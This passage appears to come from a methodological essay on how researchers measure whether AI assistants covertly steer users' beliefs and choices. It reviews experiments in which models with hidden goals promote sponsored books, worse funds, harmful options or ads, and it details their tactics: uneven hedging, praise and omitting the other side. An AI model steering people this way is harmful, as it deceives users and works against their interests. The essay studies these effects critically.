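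Asking users whose idea the conclusion was introduces the assistant as a possible source. The answers measure whether users feel the conclusion is their own, and they can feel this while knowing exactly where it came from. A resident who hears a good argument, checks it and accepts it may reasonably call the conclusion her own. General ratings of the assistant are even less informative. In an experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), most people found advisers with a hidden aim helpful, but people can find advice helpful and still know that it is slanted.

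Funnel questions start broad and become more specific. A typical sequence asks what the study was about, whether anything seemed odd, whether the assistant favored an option and, if so, what gave that impression. Participants can't go back and change earlier answers, so the tester can record which question first led each person to describe the steering correctly. Answers to later questions are weaker evidence of awareness, since someone who had noticed nothing may start to suspect the assistant when asked whether it favored an option. Some participants also keep quiet about their suspicions to avoid spoiling the study. A small payment for correct answers may help prevent this.

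A forced choice makes everyone give an answer, so it can pick up a vague impression that people wouldn't volunteer. If the tester randomly assigns half the assistants to favour the bus lane and half to favour the parking, guessing gives 50 percent correct answers. But a score above 50 percent doesn't prove that people noticed anything. Suppose 60 percent of participants choose the side their assistant favoured, and everyone assumes that the assistant agreed with them. Then 60 percent will answer correctly without having noticed the lean. The tester can avoid this by asking a random subset of participants before they make up their minds, and measuring the change in belief only in the others.

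Full disclosure shows whether people want to keep their opinion once they know how the assistant influenced it. Some people will change an answer whenever they are allowed to, so the tester needs a comparison group that can revise its answers without being told anything new. Suppose steered users rate the lane at 66 and users who read balanced wording rate it at 60. If steered users revise to 62 after disclosure and 65 without it, disclosure has removed about 3 of the 6 points.

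Any change of opinion that remains after disclosure is hard to interpret, because knowing about an influence doesn't necessarily stop it. Requarth describes a study in *Science Advances* in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the suggestions even when the researchers warned them beforehand, and didn't move back when the researchers explained the bias afterwards. Most called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. In a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, people rated their own performance higher after a computer praised them, although the researchers had repeatedly told them that the praise was unrelated to how they had done. Someone who keeps an opinion after disclosure may approve of how they formed it, or may be unable to undo the influence.

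None of these methods directly compares the effect people think an influence had on them with its actual effect. A tester can add that comparison by showing steered users the evenly worded reply and asking how they would have rated the lane if they had read that reply instead. Suppose steered users rate the lane 66 on average, and people who read the even reply rate it 60. If the steered users' average answer is 65, they have recognised only 1 of the 6 points by which the steering raised their rating.

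### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of steered users who report steering when asked. It can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate, the share of unsteered users who report it. Some of these users distrust every AI, and others say "yes" because the question suggests there was something to find.

Suppose 18 percent of steered users and 10 percent of unsteered users say that the assistant favoured one option. It would be wrong to conclude that 18 percent noticed. If a share *p* of the steered users really noticed, and the rest said "yes" as often as unsteered users do, then

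*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.10 = 0.18

which gives *p* ≈ 0.09. Only half of the apparent detections are real.

That calculation treats noticing as all or nothing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, assumes instead that everyone has some degree of suspicion and says "yes" when it passes a personal threshold. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve in both groups, and steering moves the whole curve upwards. The size of that move, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

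d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Since 18 percent of the curve lies below −0.915 and 10 percent lies below −1.282,

d′ = −0.915 − (−1.282) ≈ 0.37

A d′ of zero would mean that steered users were no more suspicious than unsteered users. At 0.37, a randomly chosen steered user is more suspicious than a randomly chosen unsteered one about 60 percent of the time, only slightly above the 50 percent expected by chance.

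d′ separates how well people notice steering from how willing they are to report it. If a more leading question raised the false-alarm rate to 40 percent, a d′ of 0.37 would correspond to a detection rate of about 54 percent. Three times as many steered users would report steering, although they would be no better at recognising it. Two studies with very different detection rates may therefore have found users equally aware of the influence, which matters when comparing the shopping experiments in which an assistant has a hidden goal.

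Estimates of d′ are imprecise in small samples. With 200 users in each group, the 95 percent interval around 0.37 runs from about 0.05 to 0.68. If nobody in one of the groups says "yes", d′ can't be calculated, so researchers usually add half a response to each count before calculating the rates.

### Why testing only the "unaware" goes wrong

Researchers cannot prove that influence is covert just by asking everyone whether they noticed it, setting aside those who say "yes", and testing whether the rest still changed their minds. As David Shanks explained in *Regressive Research* (2017), any awareness question has some error, so people who answer "no" include some who did notice. Their answers make them look less aware than they are, and if the researchers measured awareness again, the group's average would move back towards that of the whole sample. This is regression to the mean, which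 also explains why belief in the conspiracy theories dropped a little without any persuasion.

A hypothetical example shows how much misreporting can distort the results. Suppose an assistant steers 1,000 users. Half of them notice, treat the assistant's slant as a recommendation and shift their views by 10 points. The other half notice nothing and don't shift at all, so there is no covert influence. When researchers ask users whether they noticed, 60 percent of those who did say yes, and so do 10 percent of those who didn't.

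| | Noticed | Didn't notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steered users | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Answer "no" | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Average shift among those who answer "no" | 10 points | 0 points | 3.1 points |

The researchers would report that 650 "unaware" users had moved by 3.1 points on average, when all of that movement came from the 200 who had noticed. They could detect the mistake by asking a second question with the same error rates. About 25 percent of the supposedly unaware group would answer "yes", compared with 10 percent if none of them had noticed.

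Even a question that perfectly identified who noticed the lean would not fully solve the problem. People who miss a lean may also be less attentive or easier to persuade than people who spot it, so comparing only them with the whole unsteered group loses the similarity that random assignment created.

It is better to report the change in belief and d′ for the whole sample. To show influence without awareness, researchers can make the cue subtler until steered users report it no more often than unsteered users do, then check whether the beliefs of the whole steered group still change. The sample must be large enough to rule out all but a tiny d′. Researchers can also randomise awareness by telling half of the users beforehand which way the assistant leans. If the lean changes beliefs equally in both halves, its effect did not depend on users being unaware of it.

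### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

It can be difficult to tell what people noticed even when the influence on them was very large, as a trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) shows. In the trial, 50 professional analysts trained in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) analysed a dataset with Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic. Herdagdelen was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Joren and Tamkin work for the company.

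The client was a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advice service. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to expand or end it. The board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 percent. During the work, the analysts faced four decisions, each with two defensible options, and their choices could change the estimate by several percentage points.

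For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise the decision when the analysis reached it and to make the best honest case for its side. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. A Chinese account of the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the results for each decision.

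| Decision | Options | Followed the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or farms that produce more count for more | 90% |
| Method | Compare changes over time between enrolled and other farms, or compare their levels and adjust for differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or all members | 81% |

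Overall, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, with an interval from 60 to 83. Coin flips decided which option the agent favoured, so they settled most of the analysts' decisions in this trial. This contradicts the usual assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

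Most analysts had not committed to an option when the agent stated its position. According to a German report, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its position first in 77 percent of decisions, and in 39 percent the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In the 38 cases where an analyst had already expressed a preference, the analyst switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 percent when it agreed.

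The agent also favoured or opposed expansion in the final recommendation, but this had a smaller direct effect. Analysts recommended expanding the service 54 percent of the time when the agent favoured expansion and 36 percent when it opposed it, a gap that could be due to chance. But the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it makes sense that choices that move the estimate across the board's threshold would affect the advice.

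Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice in a survey, without access to their conversations. In their answers, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed every lean were about as confident in their conclusions as those who had resisted at least one (71 and 73 out of 100).

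### How far the result reaches

The agent argued honestly, so the trial is evidence of influence by arguments that people later didn't acknowledge, but it doesn't measure the effect of cues. The analysts could read the arguments on the screen, although 新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind comparing the result to subliminal manipulation. The agent usually left out why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Speaking first may also have helped it, and so may writing the code, which made its preferred option the easiest to accept.

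All 50 participants had passed a test of causal inference, but KIberblick reports that just under a third had at most two years' experience of analysis, and all were new to the cooperative's field. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) adds that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. With so few participants, only a large difference would have shown up. The study also used just one task, with synthetic data and decisions chosen because neither option was wrong. People might resist more when they have a strong reason to prefer one side.

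Deferring to the agent may have been sensible. Six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without AI made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The analysts weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so the agent may not explain the whole difference. Still, an analyst choosing between two defensible options loses little by taking a competent assistant's advice, but the problem is that someone else can decide which option it recommends.

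The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan before seeing any data prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the best result. The late registration hardly matters for a 72-point effect of a coin flip, which almost any reasonable analysis would find, but it is a bigger concern for smaller effects. The 77 and 15 percent figures were not among the trial's four registered estimates, and they depend on how the researchers coded written answers.

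### Did the analysts fail to notice the agent?

Analysts who didn't mention the agent may still have noticed its influence. The researchers asked them why they had chosen one option over the other, and "the board cares about output per hectare" is a complete answer no matter who thought of it first. Professionals who learned a method from a textbook rarely cite the textbook when they explain why they used the method. The analysts also knew that the researchers had given them the agent, so they may have seen no need to mention it. By Newell and Shanks's criteria, the question is weak on relevance because it wasn't about sources, on immediacy because it came after about an hour's work, and on sensitivity because the analysts couldn't look back at the conversation.

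Some analysts noticed the agent's influence at the time. One spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan before consulting the agent, which argued against two of his choices. He replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation." Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 48 percent did not rate the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along".

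KIberblick reports that nobody suspected the agent's position had been assigned. The analysts could see which option the agent preferred, but even a very alert one had little chance of working out why. A separate coin flip set the position for each decision, so there was no consistent pattern to notice, and an honest argument made on instruction looks the same as one made from conviction.

The 77 percent also needs a baseline, just as a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate. Some of the agent's arguments were probably standard ones that an analyst would have used anyway, though this is less likely to explain near-verbatim repetition. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, takes the results to suggest that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't justify claiming that 85 percent of the analysts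 were unaware of the agent's role.

A follow-up could ask two questions right after each decision, with the conversation still on the screen: "Which option did the agent prefer?" and "Would you have chosen the same option if it had argued for the other one?" For a neutral comparison, it should include a group whose agent makes the best case for both sides. An ordinary agent wouldn't be neutral, because Claude Code chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs even without an assigned lean.

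The second question would be informative because the trial limits how many "yes" answers can be true. A 72-point effect means that at least 72 percent of the choices depended on the coin flip, so at most 28 percent would have been the same either way. If analysts said "yes, I'd have chosen the same" about 80 percent of their choices, they would be wrong about at least 52 percent of all their choices.

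## Experiments in which the assistant has a hidden goal

The agent in the analysts' trial secretly favoured one side but had to argue for it honestly. Other researchers have given assistants a secret goal and also let them pursue it by other means, such as neglecting rival products or making things up. These experiments are the most direct evidence that an assistant can steer people without their noticing, but they show much less about how it does so.

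### The basic design

Researchers choose a target, such as one product in a range, and instruct the assistant to promote it without telling users. A comparison group gets an assistant with no such instruction. The researchers then compare how often each group chose the target and ask people what they noticed. Choosing the target at random helps, since people might otherwise pick it because it is better.

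An assistant with a goal can move people in four ways:

- **Arguments:** it gives true reasons for the target.
- **Selection:** it decides which options to mention, in what order and at what length.
- **False claims:** it invents a feature or a fault.
- **Style:** it sounds surer, warmer or more enthusiastic about the target.

The basic design measures all four together. This is enough to show that a hidden goal is dangerous, but the four have different remedies. Fact-checking, for example, would catch only the false claims.

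### Secretly sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They secretly picked a random fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

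| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books listed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The 4.4-point gap between chat without persuasion and search could easily be chance. What the models wrote about the books explains the 61 percent, not the conversational format or a place at the top of the list. The five models did not differ reliably from one another.

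Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias, so the score is not a detection rate. In the ordinary persuasion group, 22.3 percent of people reported bias, and about 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored. When the model hid its intent, 14.6 percent reported bias.

The published figures imply that about 10 percent of people reported bias in the neutral chat, where there was hardly any. Using that as the nearest thing here to a false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.54 for ordinary persuasion and 0.25 for the hidden kind. But hiding the intent also weakened the persuasion, from 34 points above the neutral chat to 14. Since d′ and the persuasive effect both fell by more than half, the models may have become harder to notice mainly because they were pushing less. This comparison is rough, partly because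 the researchers ran the labelled and hidden versions as a separate study a few weeks later.

Salvi and colleagues then compared how the persuading models described sponsored and other books. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books, and appeals to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average and scored higher on a word-count measure of confident language. For the other books, the models added caveats or dampening language 55 points more often and gave a flat, perfunctory description 42 points more often. Outright fabrication was rare, and was 3 points more common for sponsored books.

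Of eleven strategies, hedging about the other books was most strongly linked to readers choosing a sponsored one. This looks like the uneven certainty described earlier. The link doesn't prove that hedging influenced the choice, because the models chose when to hedge, and a reader who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted the model to dismiss the rest. The hedging category also includes both reasons not to buy a book, such as "some readers find the ending slow", and phrases that only sound unenthusiastic, such as "you might perhaps enjoy it".

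The stakes were also low. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and more than 60 percent of each group did. Two-route theory predicts that cues matter most in low-stakes decisions, so style may have mattered more here than it would in buying a car.

### Two funds, one of them always worse

No book is objectively the right choice, so a persuaded reader may have lost nothing. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice with a correct answer. Investors first decided how much to pay into a savings plan each period, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9 percent of the final pot, while Fund B took 6 units and 3 percent. The share of each payment that survives the fees is easy to calculate:

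- paying in 100: A leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2, and B leaves (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2
- paying in 50: A leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7, and B leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7

Later changes in the index multiply both figures equally, so for a given payment the same fund is always better. Fund A is better for payments of up to 66 units, and fund B is better for larger ones.

The experiment had 3,700 participants, including those who played advisers and banks. Each adviser promoted a fund chosen at random. Without advice, 64 percent of investors chose the better fund.

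| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank, with the bank's interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Person earning a commission | 80% | 49% |

Compared with the choices investors made on their own, the chatbot's good advice reduced mistakes by about 65 percent, and its bad advice reduced correct choices by about 46 percent. The chatbot seems to have been somewhat more persuasive when its advice was good, but not by nearly enough to protect people from the bad advice.

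Investors could see both funds and their fees on the screen, so the chatbot couldn't steer them by leaving an option out. It could truthfully stress whichever fee was lower, but any claim that the worse fund would leave the investor with more money was false. The overall result doesn't distinguish investors who gave too much weight to a true point from those who believed a false calculation.

The researchers also had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, on a nine-point scale, to try to explain why the chatbot beat the human advisers. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), the chatbot averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7, although most investors sent only one message. These ratings accounted for a considerable share of the chatbot's advantage. But a high rating could reflect good reasons as well as good delivery, and GPT-5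 mini had also written the chatbot's messages.

### A hidden goal with and without tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on whether technique adds anything. In the experiment, 233 people faced either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four options, talked to an adviser based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

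The study used three advisers. The neutral one tried to help the user. Another had the hidden goal of moving people to one harmful option, and the last had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency. *PNAS* published the study in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the *PNAS* version the hidden goal increased preference for the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. The table shows results from the 2025 version, which differ somewhat.

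| | Neutral adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Called the adviser helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the adviser helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned a possible hidden motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
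| Mentioned a possible hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

Most people called the adviser helpful even when it was working against them. Nobody asked participants about hidden motives, so the last two rows count only those who raised the subject themselves. Asking directly would probably have raised those figures in every column, including the neutral one.

The list of tactics made no clear difference to people's choices, but this is only weak evidence that technique adds nothing to a hidden goal. With about 116 decisions in each group, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 18 points or more. The adviser without the list could also draw on persuasive techniques. It had each participant's personality scores and instructions to consider their vulnerabilities, and GPT-4o's training data surely included examples of charm and guilt trips.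 The comparison therefore shows that giving a capable model a list of tactics adds little that is visible in a small study, but it doesn't show what would happen if the model couldn't use those tactics at all.

The tactics may have made the adviser easier to spot. In the financial decisions, suspicion was about twice as common when the adviser used them, but the difference could be due to chance because only about 11 people were suspicious, compared with 5 without the tactics.

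The size of the main effect also depends on the comparison. The neutral adviser was meant to help, and it moved many people to the best option, doing so in 31.7 percent of cases in the financial decisions. The gap between the advisers therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Greubel and colleagues could separate the two because they had a group with no adviser.

### Advertisements inside replies

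An operator may also want an assistant to mention a product while it helps with something else. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked personalised advertisements into its replies. For example, someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get one that recommended a particular calorie-counting app. They gave each of 179 people a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements.

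Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated replies with unlabelled advertisements more highly than replies with none. Tang and Shin (2026), two of the researchers, add in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that people found these replies friendlier and more helpful, although the advertisements made the chatbot 3 to 4 percent worse at many tasks. When the researchers disclosed the advertising, participants called it manipulative and intrusive.

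The higher ratings are hard to interpret. People may have liked the replies because naming an app makes a diet plan more specific and so more useful, or because promotional language tends to be cheerful. Liking a reply is also different from buying the app. Tang and Shin report that the advertisements influenced people's choices of products, and many participants said the same. But as the shoppers with the stockings showed, people can wrongly report or wrongly deny being influenced.

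According to Tang and Shin, OpenAI was introducing ads in ChatGPT in May 2026 but said the ads would not alter the chatbot's replies. That promise rules out the kind of advertising Tang and Shin tested. An outsider could check it by comparing replies to the same question with and without an advertiser.

### Assistants that finish your sentences

A writing assistant can try to persuade users through the text it suggests, without addressing them directly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). In a survey afterwards, they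 were also more likely than people who had written without AI to say they held that opinion.

A change in the text alone would be weak evidence of persuasion, since writers may accept suggestions just to save effort. The survey result matters more, but it has at least two possible explanations. The suggestions may have contained reasons that the writers found convincing, or writing for one side may have moved them towards that side.

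Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), the *Science Advances* study mentioned earlier. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The news aggregator Particle.news reports in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* that attitudes shifted by roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people did not accept the suggested text.

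The researchers included a group that read similar suggestions as fixed text instead of receiving them while writing. The live assistant influenced people more than the fixed text did, according to the abstract reproduced on the research blog beSpacific. Since the content was roughly the same and only the way people encountered it changed, this suggests that part of the effect came from something other than the information in the suggestions. The cause wasn't necessarily style, because people may have paid more attention to a suggestion that appeared in the middle of their own sentence, or felt more committed to an opinion they were helping to write.

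### Labels, warnings and disclosed interests

All three of the attempts to protect people by telling them something had disappointing results, but they told people different things.

In the book experiment, labels identified each sponsored book and a notice warned people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some titles. Sponsored choices fell by 5.7 points, and the interval for the change ran from roughly −12.5 to +1. The labels may therefore have done nothing, or they may have removed up to a third of the effect. The detection score reached only 35 percent, which is odd because the labels showed the answer on the screen. Some people may have noticed the label but not thought of an openly sponsored book as evidence of bias. Others may never have seen it, since half of the people who received labelled advertisements in Tang's experiment reported noticing no advertising language. Asking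 people right after their choice whether their book had a label would distinguish these two groups, which matters because a bigger label would help only the people who missed it.

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but they did not know which fund paid it. They had to work out that it was probably the recommended fund, and even then they couldn't tell whether the advice was wrong. In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg concludes that transparency about the use of AI is not enough and that providers should have to align their advice with customers' interests. The experiment supports the first conclusion, but it tested only one kind of disclosure, and a more informative kind was possible.

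Neither a warning nor a later explanation of the assistant's bias helped in the writing experiments. Williams-Ceci found this surprising because warnings can protect people against misinformation. One possible reason is that a warning about misinformation often identifies a claim to reject, whereas a biased assistant may offer only reasonable sentences for one side. A writer who knows about the bias still doesn't know what sentences could have been offered for the other side. A better test of disclosure would include those sentences, for example by showing suggestions from an assistant with the opposite bias.

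Telling participants afterwards which books were sponsored had a modest effect on their choices. The share who kept their book instead of taking the dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by the same amount in the group that had seen labels all along. Salvi and colleagues take the large majority of them who still kept their books as a sign of genuine conviction. But participants could only exchange the book for a dollar, not for a different book, so someone who regretted being steered might still have kept it.

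### Which groups are missing

An experiment can separate the four kinds of influence only if it has a group in which just one of them changes. Most of these experiments have no such group. *The Illusion of Choice*, an extreme case, tested an assistant that looks up documents before answering, and combined poisoned sources with instructions to reframe what the assistant found. People's decisions became up to 50 percentage points less accurate, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the poisoned sources from that of the framing.

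| Experiment | Arguments | Selection | False claims | Style | A group that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored books | Yes | List order mattered little, but other books got less space | Rare | Praise and uneven hedging | Same claims about each book, with uneven certainty |
| Two funds | Yes | Both funds always visible | Likely when promoting the worse fund | Mixed with argument in the ratings | A chatbot limited to true statements |
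| Hidden-goal advisers | Yes | All four options visible | Rare in the version with tactics | Charm and flattery | A helpful adviser that uses the same charm |
| Advertisements | Some | Yes, by introducing a product | Possible | Friendlier replies | The same product, mentioned without praise |
| Writing assistants | Yes | Yes, by suggesting one side | Possible | Probably minor | Equal suggestions for both sides, with one side worded more surely |
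| Analysts' agent | Yes | Usually left out the other side's case | Not allowed | Not varied | The same case in hedged wording |

The book experiment would be the easiest to extend, because it already has two of the four groups needed to separate style from content:

| Share choosing a sponsored book | Even wording | Surer and warmer about sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good case for every book | 26.8% | Not tested |
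| Better case for sponsored books | Not tested | 61.2% |

The top row would use matched replies. If the top-right group were also near 27 percent, style would do little without a better case. If the bottom-left group were near 61 percent, the better case would be enough by itself. Results in between would show how much style and the better case each contribute and whether they strengthen each other. With about 400 people in each group, as in the original, the experiment would probably detect a 10-point effect of style. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,300 in each group.

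## Measuring influence in everyday use

When researchers pay people to discuss one topic with an assistant for ten minutes, they measure its effect on an attentive audience. In everyday use, people may never raise the topic, may skim the reply, or may leave after the first line. An assistant's influence on its users as a whole therefore depends on how many of them raise the topic and how much of the reply they read, as well as on how persuasive its replies are.

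### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply an older distinction from political science between whether voters receive a message and whether they then accept or reject it. Most experiments on AI persuasion ensure that participants receive the message and measure whether they accept it.

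In an experiment with 5,198 people, Chen and colleagues found that chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for immigrants' access to college funding and other benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Five weeks later, the increase was still 0.21 points. A three-minute video of a teacher had about the same effect. On the main question, whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, support rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still up by about 5 a month later.

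The researchers then advertised a similar chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, or about 0.9 percent. Even if the conversation moved all 73 as much as it moved the paid participants, the lasting effect averaged over everyone who saw the advertisement would be tiny:

0.009 × 5 points ≈ 0.04 points

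Video advertisements probably lose much of their effect outside experiments too. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would survive if it ran on YouTube as an advertisement that viewers could ignore but not skip. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. These are informed guesses, and their spread shows that the size of the loss is very uncertain.

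The guesses also affect the paper's best-known result, that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video. Chen and colleagues assumed that videos keep 1 percent of their experimental effect and chatbots keep all of it. If videos instead keep 14 percent, the median guess, the cost by video falls to about $7. The researchers acknowledge both assumptions, but the comparison depends on them too heavily to show which method is cheaper.

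Newer models are better at persuading people once a conversation has started. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But being more persuasive doesn't make people more likely to start a conversation with a model.

An everyday assistant has a different problem from a campaign. It already has its users' attention, but they choose the subject. Someone who asks which phone to buy will almost certainly receive a lean towards one brand, while someone who only asks for recipes will never receive a lean on trade policy. For all users together,

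average effect = share of users who receive the influence × average effect on those users

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion under conditions much closer to everyday use. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without this behaviour. The third used this second version, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

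| | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was about a tenth of the open one in standard deviations (SD), and a twentieth on the yes-or-no question. It may have been zero. By a rough calculation, the 95 percent interval around the covert estimate of 0.034 SD runs from about −0.02 to 0.09, assuming that the three groups were equal in size and that people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8. Under any reasonable assumptions, a sample this large rules out a covert effect near the open effect of 0.36 SD.

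The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than the effects of arguments from the first weeks. This can explain only part of the gap. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded to 40 percent of its original size, it would still be about 0.14 SD, four times the covert effect.

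The more important question is how many people received the arguments. A shift of 0.034 SD across a whole group is compatible with very different effects on the people who discussed the policy:

| Share of the group who discussed the policy (invented) | Average effect on those people |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |

Covert arguments hardly work in the first row. In the last row, they work about as well as an open attempt to persuade, but few people encounter them. Both cases pose the same risk today, but the risk in the last row would grow quickly if the policy became major news and many more people asked about it. An auditor should therefore report both the average effect and how often the topic came up.

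A small shift also doesn't show whether the influence was covert in the relevant sense. The chatbot argued without announcing its purpose, but some users may have noticed and resisted. Comparing detection and false-alarm rates would show whether users noticed.

### What the small effect means for other kinds of influence

The experiment tested arguments about one policy, so its result doesn't directly apply to style. But a stylistic bias toward one side faces the same obstacle, since an assistant can sound surer about that side only when the policy comes up. By contrast, a manner that makes people trust the assistant in general can build that trust in every conversation, including those about recipes. The effect would appear later, when the user asks for advice on something important.

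Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is strong for political opinions, because the openly persuasive conversation had ten times the effect and few people open a chatbot to have their politics challenged.

It is much weaker for decisions that people ask for help with. The readers in the sponsored-books experiment came to choose a book, and the analysts with the biased coding agent came to do an analysis. Those studies were artificial in other ways, but real shoppers and analysts also start the conversation themselves. The same applies to the garage's assistant, since almost everyone who uses it wants to discuss a car.

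Arguing against people's existing views is also hard. An assistant that always leans the same way would sometimes talk to people who already agree and sometimes to people with no opinion, who may be easier to persuade.

A small average shift can still matter if an assistant has many users. One percent of 100 million users is a million people. If one percent of voters switched from one candidate to the other in a two-way race, the gap between the candidates would change by two points, enough to decide a close election. An assistant could also slant its answers on many topics at once. But the experiment measured opinions on a policy, not votes, and the effect it estimated might be zero, however many users the assistant has.

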